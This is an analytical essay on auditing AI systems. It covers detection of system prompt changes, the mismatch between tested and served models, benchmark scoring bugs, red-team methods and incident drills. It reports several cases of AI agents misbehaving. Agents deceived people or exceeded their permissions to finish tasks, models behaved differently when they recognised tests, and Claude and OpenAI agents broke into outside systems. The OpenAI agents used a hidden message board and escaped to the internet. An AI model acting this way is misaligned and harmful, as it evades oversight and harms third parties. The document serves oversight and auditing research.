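A company can change a prompt without telling anybody. Brundage and colleagues found little research on how outsiders might notice such a change, but Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested one way to detect one without access to the prompt or the model's internal workings. They adapted it from Prompt Detective, which checks whether two products use the same prompt.

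The auditor writes a few open-ended questions on a sensitive subject, asks the chatbot each one many times, and saves the answers. The auditor later asks the same questions again. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists in each batch, and measures how similar the two averages are.

A chatbot's answers vary from run to run, so some difference is normal. To find out how much, the software pools the old and new answers to each question, splits them at random into two batches, and measures the similarity again, repeating this many times. If only 12 of 1,000 random splits produce batches at least as different as the original ones, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Kröger and Barkett flagged a change when the share was below 5%.

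In the first experiment, the researchers added a religious belief to a short prompt and asked general questions about religion. The method caught 73 of 77 changes to GPT-4o's prompt and raised one false alarm in 23 comparisons where nothing had changed. They then made the task harder by giving the model a belief in a conspiracy theory, telling it not to mention the belief, and asking only about politics in general. The method caught all 62 changes. It also caught the change in all 37 tests with the long prompt that xAI had published for its Grok 4 model, although those tests all used the same altered version.

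An auditor cannot tell from an alarm what the company changed or whether the change matters, since even correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt can set one off. Frequent checks also produce false alarms. With a 5% threshold, an auditor who tested an unchanged chatbot every day would get about 18 a year. And if the shop's chatbot had orders to flatter customers from its first day, there would be no change to detect. The method is mainly useful for deciding when to ask the company for its records.

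### The Grok incident

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things, and continued for hours. Neumann and colleagues describe its claims as false.

xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, which news reports attributed to an employee. According to the company, the change told Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic, and whoever made it had got around the normal review. xAI reversed the change. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock. But it never published the altered prompt, as Kröger and Barkett note, so outsiders cannot compare the instruction with the answers it produced.

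The incident is some evidence for reading prompts, since anyone who had seen the altered instruction before it took effect would probably have guessed what would happen. An auditor who came once a year would almost certainly not have seen it. But if the auditor had asked an engineer to demonstrate a prompt change, it might have become clear well before May that one person could make one alone.

A change log that employees could not bypass would have recorded the new wording, who made the change and when, and that nobody was listed as approving it. This would have helped xAI find the cause quickly and let an auditor check the company's explanation. It would have prevented the change only if the system also required a second person's approval. Users noticed the problem on their own because Grok's answers were so bizarre, but they might never have noticed an instruction to be slightly kinder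 about one politician.

Publishing Grok's system prompts did not prevent it from adopting racist personas and engaging in hate speech in July 2025, which Neumann and colleagues recount in their study of users. They also reproduce some of the prompt changes from xAI's public record. On 9 July, xAI deleted an instruction not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. It added a similar instruction on 12 July. On 15 July, it told Grok to base its answers on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

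An outsider could follow all this almost as it happened, which had been impossible in May. The public record was good evidence of what xAI had changed and when. An auditor would probably have needed xAI's internal messages to learn why the company restored an instruction it had just removed.

### System prompts in federal procurement

The US government already accepts system prompts as evidence when it buys AI. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Neumann and colleagues note in their review that a supplier may show it meets the neutrality requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents.

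That December, the White House budget director sent agencies *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which gives guidance on the order. Suppliers must provide basic documents such as a system card, which usually does not include the prompt. Agencies may ask for more, including the instructions that the developer, the supplier or another company has added. They may also ask for test results, so a supplier may have to provide these along with its prompt.

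The guidance does not explain how to check whether a prompt works. A supplier could add "Be neutral and nonpartisan" to its prompt the day before submitting it, and an agency might accept the prompt without asking the model any political questions. Hickok (2026) also objects that the guidance lets suppliers evaluate themselves.

Developers that follow the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice give the system prompt to the model's testers, who can then compare the instructions with the model's answers. However, Neumann and colleagues found no requirement in the code to log changes to the prompt or to repeat the tests when it changes.

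### What a prompt audit can prove

An auditor with access to a company's records can establish that an instruction existed, who wrote and approved it, and when it took effect. This could be very important in court. If a company claims that its chatbot flattered a vulnerable user by accident, an approved instruction never to contradict users would be hard to reconcile with that claim. The auditor needs complete records and separate proof that the prompt on file is the one in use.

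An auditor has to test a chatbot before concluding that it follows a good instruction in its system prompt. A chatbot can also have bad habits even if its prompt contains no bad instructions, because sycophancy, for example, can come from training. When GPT-4o became too flattering, OpenAI changed its system prompt but also had to adjust the model itself.

The auditor can learn more by testing the chatbot with and without a particular instruction. If the shop's chatbot gives the safety line's number in 198 of 200 conversations about smoke, but in only 150 when the auditor removes the instruction to give it, the instruction helps. If the chatbot gives the number 198 times either way, the shop could delete the instruction without making its customers less safe, even though its AISPA score would fall.

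## Whether reported test results can be trusted

An auditor has to check whether the shop has changed its chatbot since the test, whether the program that marked the answers had a bug, whether the tester had enough time, and whether the chatbot detected that it was being tested and behaved more carefully than usual. Outsiders often cannot even tell whether the chatbot has changed.

### Is the tested system the one people use?

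A "chain of custody" is the record police keep of everyone who handles a piece of evidence, so that a court can tell it is the same item they collected. AI researchers have borrowed the term for records that would connect a safety test to the system customers use.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reviewed the public documentation of 13 providers: seven developers and six companies that host models. The researchers checked whether each provider identified the exact version the developer tested, showed customers which version they were using, and explained which later changes lead to new tests or limit the old results. None of the 13 did all three. They also ran four small experiments, in which behaviour varied with the service supplying the DeepSeek V3 model, with the language of the question, and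 over 30 days. The researchers could not tell why, because nothing tied the systems to a particular tested version.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found much the same at nine developers and seven hosts. Seven of the developers publish safety scores, but only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested. Some of its scores for dangerous skills, though, were the highest across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. No developer gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering their questions was the one in the safety report.

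OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Businesses that build on the model can choose a dated version, such as the one from 7 August 2025, but the card does not state which dated version the scores are for.

A developer can also replace a model but keep its name. DeepSeek offered "deepseek-chat" for 19 months and replaced the model behind that name in a series of ten releases, though it did announce the changes. If the appliance shop had built its chatbot on deepseek-chat, the chatbot's model would have changed repeatedly without the shop doing anything.

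Abraham and Bucknall found that outsiders cannot confirm which model they are using, but this does not mean companies are secretly swapping models. They used only public information, and one of them did the scoring, though the other checked the evidence. An auditor with confidential access might be able to confirm which model is in use from internal records.

Even the same version can behave differently for different customers. By default, Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a bigger difference, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. For eleven months, the company's contractors had used its models without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Even a good test of those filters would not have shown how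 the models behaved in the contractors' 133 million exchanges.

Outsiders could look for such differences by rerunning a developer's tests on the public product. But six of the nine developers' terms of service restrict benchmarking, or restrict competing uses in language broad enough to cover it.

### What compression can change

Open models, which anyone can download, create another gap between testing and use. Developers usually test the full-size model, while many people use a compressed one. Each of a model's weights usually takes up 16 bits of memory, and rounding them to fewer bits, which is called quantization, can shrink a model enough to run on a laptop.

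In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) tested two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, at several levels of compression. He also tested a version of Qwen that another developer had retrained to use about one bit per weight. He asked each model to continue articles that opened with a stereotype, and AI judges recorded how often it challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype. Without compression, Qwen did so in 85.6% of its answers and Gemma in 63.4%.

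Moderate compression, down to four bits per weight, kept both models within 5 percentage points of their full-size rates. At 2.8 bits or fewer, the rates fell by 25 to 54 points. The two most compressed Qwen versions often just repeated the opening they had been given. Gemma at 2.2 bits and the one-bit model still wrote new text, and endorsed the stereotype 17 and 20 points more often, respectively. A second AI judge gave a similar figure for the one-bit model but an increase of only 5 points for Gemma, so the size of Gemma's increase is uncertain.

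An auditor who used only the standard safety checks would have seen much less of this. In the two heavily compressed models that kept writing, scores on refusing harmful requests and on multiple-choice bias questions got worse by 3 to 8 points at most. Those drops might have prompted a closer look, but neither kind of test measures whether a model corrects a stereotype.

The label on a compressed model is not a reliable guide to how compressed it is. Two versions sold as "3-bit" used more than four bits per weight because some parts of the model stayed at higher precision. In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, an article for Tech Policy Press, Ferrara (2026) asks evaluators to state the precision and configuration they tested. This would take developers almost no effort. His figures are a good reason to retest heavily compressed models, but they do not suggest that every compressed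 model needs a full new audit.

### Signed records and hardware attestation

A developer could use a hash to link a test to a product. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing even one word of the file will almost certainly change the hash. The developer would calculate hashes for the model's weights, system prompt, filters and settings, list them in the safety report, and add a digital signature. An auditor could later recalculate the hashes from the files on the company's servers and check whether they match those in the report.

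The signature proves who made the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record was true. A dishonest developer could sign the hash of a well-behaved model and serve customers a different one, and the customers would have no way of knowing.

Hardware attestation would make this harder. The server's chip contains a secret key from its manufacturer. The chip measures the software it loads and signs the measurement with the key, and the customer's computer compares the measurement with the published hash before sending a question. Customers then have to trust the chip's manufacturer more and the developer less. A developer could still send some questions to servers that don't use attestation. Attestation also identifies the program without showing whether it is safe.

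The simpler parts of this, hashes and digital signatures, are decades old and ready to use. Abraham and Bucknall found that one host, Replicate, already identifies each model version by a hash and keeps old versions available. The other 15 companies offered nothing equivalent. Attestation is less mature for this purpose. Cloud companies already use it to protect customers' data, but a frontier model runs on many chips at once, and attestation would have to cover all of them. OpenMined's trial of sealed evaluations used only small models.

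Even with a perfect record, the auditor would have to decide which changes matter. Abraham and Bucknall suggest that a developer log any change to a component such as the prompt or a filter, update its documentation if the model's answers drift past a set limit, and repeat the full evaluation if the model gains a dangerous skill or begins refusing far fewer requests. They offer their numerical limits only as examples. A developer that knew the questions used to measure drift could also keep the model's answers to them steady while its other answers changed, which is another reason for auditors to keep their questions secret.

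### Errors in the test itself

A test can also give the wrong result when it is run on the right model. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) set out to check whether five well-known safety tests measure what they are supposed to. They altered the questions and measured how the scores of two small open models changed, but they found so many faults in their own software that their paper, *Auditing the Audit*, is about those faults instead.

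They sort the faults into five kinds:

- changes to the questions that never reached the part of the software that calculates the score;
- a program that misread the models' answers;
- a scoring method that did not match the one the test's designers intended;
- a mistake in calculating the margin of error;
- a summary figure that could mean opposite things on different tests.

The misreading happened on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The program searched each reply for an answer in an expected format. It found one in only 44% of one model's replies and marked the rest wrong by default. The appliance shop could easily make the same mistake. If its program searches for "30 days" and the chatbot writes "thirty days", the program will mark a correct answer wrong, and a change in the chatbot's writing style will look like a change in its accuracy.

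The scoring fault was worse, because it made a bad result look excellent. CrowS-Pairs tests for bias using pairs of sentences, one more stereotypical than the other, and the software had treated the more stereotypical sentence as the correct answer. One model's score of 0.99 looked like near-perfect fairness, but it meant the model had preferred the stereotypical sentence almost every time.

Li and colleagues introduced another fault while fixing an earlier one, and noticed it only when they inspected the output for individual questions. An auditor therefore needs to see each answer and its mark, as well as the total. Reading even 50 marked answers would probably have exposed both the reversed scoring and the unreadable answers. The researchers also want auditors to publish a list of the faults they found, including the wrong figures readers would otherwise have believed.

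This is one team's experience with two models, so it does not show how common such faults are. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) checked cybersecurity tests for 15 kinds of fault and explains that their effects can be hard to measure, sometimes because nobody can reconstruct the original settings. A company that wants an auditor to be able to repeat its test next year has to save the software and settings along with the score.

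### How long outsiders get

The table shows how long outside testers had with some models before release. The figures come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled with an AI model's help and partly checked by hand.

| Model | Released | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
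| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute; Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The EU's code of practice gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most test methods and severe risks, and the AEF-1 standard gives the same figure for substantially new systems. None of the testing periods in the table is that long. Many companies do not disclose how long their testers had, so the periods in the table may not be typical.

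A short test that finds a serious problem is good evidence of that problem, but one that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, because the tester may have run out of time before trying the right thing. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the model's release. It expected the experiments it needed to take too long to develop, so it declined to give a formal assessment, which was more useful to readers than a rushed report that found no problems.

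More time would not remove every limit on outside testing. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks but could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities because too few of the tasks were hard enough. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. This gave METR far more evidence than it could have produced itself, but any mistake in Anthropic's scores could carry over into METR's assessment. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

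Companies also differ in what they let testers use. A 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai reported giving some outside testers models that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. This helps testers measure what a model could do for a criminal who got past its safeguards. Google reported switching off its filters for some testers. The comparison lists no outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. xAI reported the longest testing period, more than five weeks, but did not name its testers, so outsiders cannot ask them about the testing.

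### When a model recognises a test

AI models can recognise some tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Invented test scenarios are often tidier than real life, and a model may have read about similar ones during training. If a model behaves better than usual when it recognises a test, its score exaggerates how well it behaves with customers.

Whether a model recognizes that it is being tested matters most when the test measures what the model tends to do, because a model that declines to flatter an obviously invented customer may still flatter a real one. Solving a difficult coding problem shows that a model has the ability to do so, even if it recognized the test.

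Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledges as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". According to the Future of Life Institute, two outside organisations, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, looked for evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The UK institute checked its results by removing key features of its test scenarios. If a model behaves differently once a telltale detail is removed, its original score was probably partly a reaction to that detail. If its behaviour stays the same, the model may still be aware of the test, because the tester may have removed the wrong detail.

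A model can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to released versions. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how Claude treats ordinary customers, though they clearly show that somebody should have checked the connection.

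Anthropic had found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 test records. The search had missed some records, which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic discovered this only while collecting material for METR's outside review, before METR had read anything. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as severe.

Records of ordinary use are the best check on whether a model behaves differently in tests. The shop's auditor could compare how often the chatbot corrects invented customers with how often it corrected real ones last month. But only the company has those records, and the auditor would need a way to read them without exposing customers' private conversations.

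### METR's assessment of four companies

METR has also tried assessing whole companies instead of one model at a time. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also disclosed unpublished information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and how quickly the models were improving.

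METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It considered whether the agents were able to do this, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, along with information from the companies. Its *Progress Report* (2026) explains that, to judge whether agents might try to misbehave, METR gave little weight to benchmarks of models' usual behaviour or to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour. It relied more on real incidents, including some that the companies had reported privately, and on cheating during its own tests. This is a sensible response to evaluation awareness, although it misses incidents that nobody noticed.

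METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or did things they weren't permitted to do in order to finish the work, or to appear to have finished it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something extreme to gain long-term power. It concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment in February or March, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected this conclusion to become less reassuring within months as the models improved.

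No company had the right to approve the public report, and METR calls this an improvement on earlier arrangements. METR first wrote each company a private report, and the company decided which of its unpublished information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, sent the companies a draft a week before publication, and made small changes in response to their comments.

The companies still had a lot of influence. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could have withdrawn without METR telling the public. Companies could also remove or anonymise unpublished details, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the missing material mattered a great deal to its conclusions.

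METR is unusually frank about its incentives. It admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main question. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, though customers or regulators would probably have wanted them.

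The report is good evidence that several competing companies can be assessed in depth, but weaker evidence that the same arrangement would work with a company that had something serious to hide, because that company could have left. Under a legal requirement like the one in Illinois, a company could not leave quietly, although the Illinois audit may involve much less access to models.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

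In its August risk report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from their known bad tendencies is low. One section contains a review of the argument by Claude, which is Anthropic's own model and not a third party.

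*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) gave METR's opinion. METR's best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had claimed. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well.

The appliance shop could reach a similar conclusion about its chatbot. It might be confident that the chatbot will not hand out thousands of dollars in refunds, mainly because the chatbot cannot access the payment system. That is a good reason, but it stops applying once the shop connects the two. METR's agreement with Anthropic has the same weakness, since the next model may be more capable.

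Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", meaning it could not establish that the models had no harmful aims or tendencies. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

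The reviewers described their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report and assessed its argument without testing the models or inspecting the company's records for this purpose. The review would be hard to place above the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion at its request.

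METR had twice reached similar verdicts earlier in the year. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's argument about AI that automates AI research, it accepted the conclusion but thought the evidence was inadequate. These criticisms are more useful to a regulator than METR's agreement with the conclusions, because they show what Anthropic would have to improve before anyone could rely on its argument for a more capable model.

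Anthropic has since given METR more access. From October 2026, six METR staff could use the company's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessors, and Anthropic could not veto the risk analysis they published, according to Akinai's *Anthropic Gives Six at METR Employee-Level Access* (2026, in Japanese).

Assessors given more access have not always been able to publish more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

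In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. To check that judgement, an outsider would need to see much of the evidence that Anthropic had removed.

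## What red-team exercises and drills can show

An auditor should judge a company's red-team exercises and its drills separately, because a company could have a chatbot that is very hard to break but nobody on duty at weekends to respond if someone does break it.

### What a red team should record

An auditor needs a record of the exercise to interpret the eleven times the appliance shop's red team made its chatbot fail. The record below is invented.

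| What to record | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| People | Four customer-service staff and two hired security testers |
| Skill | Both testers had broken chatbots before; the staff had not |
| Time | 150 hours in total, over one week |
| Access | The public website; the testers could also read the system prompt |
| System | The version of 3 March, with the refund filter on |
| Instructions | Get the chatbot to promise a refund the shop does not owe, or to call a recalled heater safe |
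| Success | Two managers agree that a customer would have believed the answer |
| Findings | All eleven, including two that nobody could reproduce |
| Fixes | The shop fixed nine faults; eight fixes held when the attackers tried again |

The ninth fix failed because the shop had blocked one sentence and the attackers reworded it. A retest that only repeated the original attack would have missed this. If the entry on access shows that nine of the eleven successes came from the two testers who had read the system prompt, the shop should worry more about a leak of the prompt than about ordinary customers.

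In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported more than 9,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers. In one exercise, two outside groups spent two weeks trying to hijack ChatGPT with instructions hidden in material it would read. They reported 47 findings, including ten notable issues, and OpenAI wrote that it had dealt with the relevant ones before launch. Readers cannot tell from the card what most of the findings were or which ones OpenAI decided not to fix. OpenAI has a good reason not to publish a list of unfixed faults, but it could show the list to an auditor in confidence.

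### How much the instructions matter

Red-team exercises differ so much that their results are hard to compare. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them conducted by people and 190 automated. Some exercises lasted 30 minutes and others two weeks, and the testers were members of the public in some and licensed professionals in others. One team was told to "make the AI behave badly", while other teams were given a single risk to investigate and a list of its subcategories. Some instructions did not define what counted as a harmful answer. Many organisations published their instructions in full, but others withheld them to prevent misuse or mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions.

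Feffer and colleagues then tested whether the wording of the instructions changes the results. They took the instructions from five real exercises, including ones run by Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, and had a language model rewrite each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. The detail could range from a general term such as "physical harm" to the name of a particular poison. This produced 45 sets of instructions. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five models, for 22,500 attacks in all.

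The vaguest and the most detailed instructions led to more successful attacks than those in between. Short and long instructions also led to more successful attacks than medium-length ones. Successful attacks were more common with instructions that included examples and less common with instructions that defined the harm.

The attackers were AI models, so human teams might respond differently. The lengths, examples and definitions were also combined in only five original texts, so their effects are hard to separate. But the experiment is a good reason for auditors to ask for the instructions, because a company that wanted a low count might get one just by rewording them.

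Other researchers describe the same lack of structure. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports no consensus on what an exercise should cover or how to assess it, and says that most employees who do this work have limited training in language, culture, law or ethics. An engineer who can trick a chatbot into issuing a refund may not notice when it reinforces a customer's delusion. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) draws on an earlier review by Feffer and others to warn that red-teaming can become "a mere security theater".

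Even a well-run exercise does little good if the findings stay in one company. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) contrasts AI red-teaming with ordinary cybersecurity, where testers routinely report what they find to everyone affected. In one case, OpenAI fixed a flaw after researchers disclosed it, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

### Estimating what nobody found

Suppose the shop hires two teams that work separately. Team A finds 30 flaws and Team B finds 20, and 10 flaws are on both lists. Together they found 40 different flaws (30 + 20 − 10).

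Team A found 30 flaws in the chatbot and Team B found 20, including 10 of Team A's. If Team B found about a third of all the flaws, as it did of Team A's, then there are about 60 in total. The teams found 40 between them, so about 20 remain undiscovered. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish. They mark the fish in one catch and see how many marked ones turn up in the next. The estimated total is the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by the overlap. For the chatbot, that is 30 × 20 ÷ 10 = 60.

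An estimate based on an overlap of only 10 depends heavily on chance. Even if every flaw were equally easy to find, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to the high 70s.

In practice, some flaws are much easier to find than others. Both teams will probably try shouting at the chatbot until it offers a refund. Few people will discover that it gives bad advice about heaters when a customer switches from English to Polish halfway through. The easy flaws end up on both lists, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. Suppose the chatbot really has 105 flaws, most of them subtle:

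| | Flaws in the chatbot | Team A finds | Team B finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 15 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Subtle | 90 | 18 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 105 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

The two teams report the same numbers as before, so the estimate is still 60 flaws in total, with 20 missed. They have actually missed 65, of which 64 are subtle.

Teams that swap tips or learn their tricks from the same websites also make the estimate too low. The estimate can be too high if the teams look in different places. If Team A tests only refunds and Team B tests only safety advice, their lists will hardly overlap, however few flaws there are. Someone also has to decide when two findings count as the same flaw. If both teams had the same task and worked separately, an auditor could reasonably treat 20 as a rough minimum and ask the shop to pay for a third team.

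OpenAI could have let readers make this estimate for GPT-5 by publishing how many of the 47 findings came from both groups.

The method does not work if the teams find nothing. If 300 randomly chosen attacks all fail, such attacks probably succeed less than 1% of the time. But real attackers do not choose at random, and they will try something else if their first 300 attempts fail. The auditor can conclude only that people with this much skill, access and time did not break the system.

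### What OpenAI noticed before the Hugging Face breach

A real incident tests a company's response better than a drill can, though it harms others. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. The technical report OpenAI published gives a detailed timeline of what the company's staff noticed and what they did about it.

On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to the hacking test and found that the agents were using an internal server to message one another. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

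On 5 July, after the server failed, staff discovered that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and restricted what agents could do on the system. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the agents had built a message board, or why that mattered. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

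The agents reached the public internet the next day and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not start the investigation that uncovered this until after another alert on 19 July. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contacted Hugging Face and concluded that the agents were probably responsible. It told the public on 21 July. OpenAI took 11 days to react to the agents' escape, but notified Hugging Face within about a day of starting its investigation.

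Hugging Face noticed sooner, and announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July that it had detected an intrusion earlier that week. It did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

The agents ran without several safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, including filters that block dangerous hacking requests, system prompts with instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the system prompt and software from its coding product could cut attacks on forbidden systems to less than 1% of the previous rate. The incident is therefore weak evidence about the risks to OpenAI's ordinary customers, but much better evidence about how well the company monitored its own research.

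OpenAI has since expanded a system that monitors models' written reasoning, and believes the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. An auditor could check this by running the saved records through the system. However, the 27 June alert also reached OpenAI's staff in time, and they let the test continue.

Most of this comes from OpenAI. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check the main findings. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined how the models behaved but did not focus on how OpenAI's staff responded. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI*.

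### What a drill would have revealed

Suppose OpenAI had held an unannounced drill in early June, using a harmless program that scanned the research network as an agent might. The on-call staff would probably have traced the scanning to its source, as they did on 27 June, and then let it continue. An observer could have asked them what evidence they would need before stopping a test and who was allowed to stop it.

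OpenAI has since set clearer rules. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring system finds something concerning. Staff called to a severe alert should pause the activity if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds. An auditor could check all of this in an afternoon by timing the responses.

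A drill could also have timed how long OpenAI needed to shut down every copy of a model. During the real incident, staff reported shutting down all work using the affected family of models by 23 July, three days after they made the connection with Hugging Face. On 29 July they found and shut down another version.

Hugging Face could have learned from a drill too. Its staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attackers' commands, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The staff switched to an open model on their own computers, and now advise other companies to have one ready. Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, so weekend cover was probably a weakness.

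It is easy to think of the right drill after the event. If OpenAI had held a drill in early June, it might have rehearsed the theft of its model weights, which would have taught its staff little about agents that leave each other messages. Even so, the drill would have made them work out who could shut things down.

### The drills held so far

AI companies disclose little about their drills. OpenAI told Axios in October 2026 that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" in preparedness exercises, while Anthropic declined to comment. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that AI executives were also planning for a public revolt after a disaster, mainly by educating members of Congress. This planning might help a company withstand the political reaction to a disaster, but it would not help its engineers detect the disaster itself.

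*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a promise from Anthropic's safety framework: "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios." The scenarios included stolen model weights and severe failures of a released model's safeguards. The review gave Anthropic only 50% for its incident procedures, partly because Anthropic promised to develop them rather than describing existing ones. If the promise is still in the framework when the Illinois audits begin, an auditor could check it by asking for the date of each exercise, a list of participants and a record of what Anthropic changed afterwards.

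Governments have been more open. In June 2024 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, brought together more than 50 AI experts for a four-hour exercise about a security incident involving an AI system. Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia took part, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). In a second exercise, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tested a draft guide to sharing information during an incident. CISA has since released scenarios from the exercises on its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* page for other organisations to use.

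*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes AI crisis exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks. The officials had not agreed in advance when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating that instead of responding. They also had no reliable way to assess the model themselves and had to depend on what its developer told them. In the second half, an equally capable open model appeared, and the government lost the influence it had through FlowGPT's developer.

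The research organisation RAND has run similar exercises in which participants play the US National Security Council. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, participants had to respond to ambiguous signs that a leading laboratory might have lost control of an AI system.

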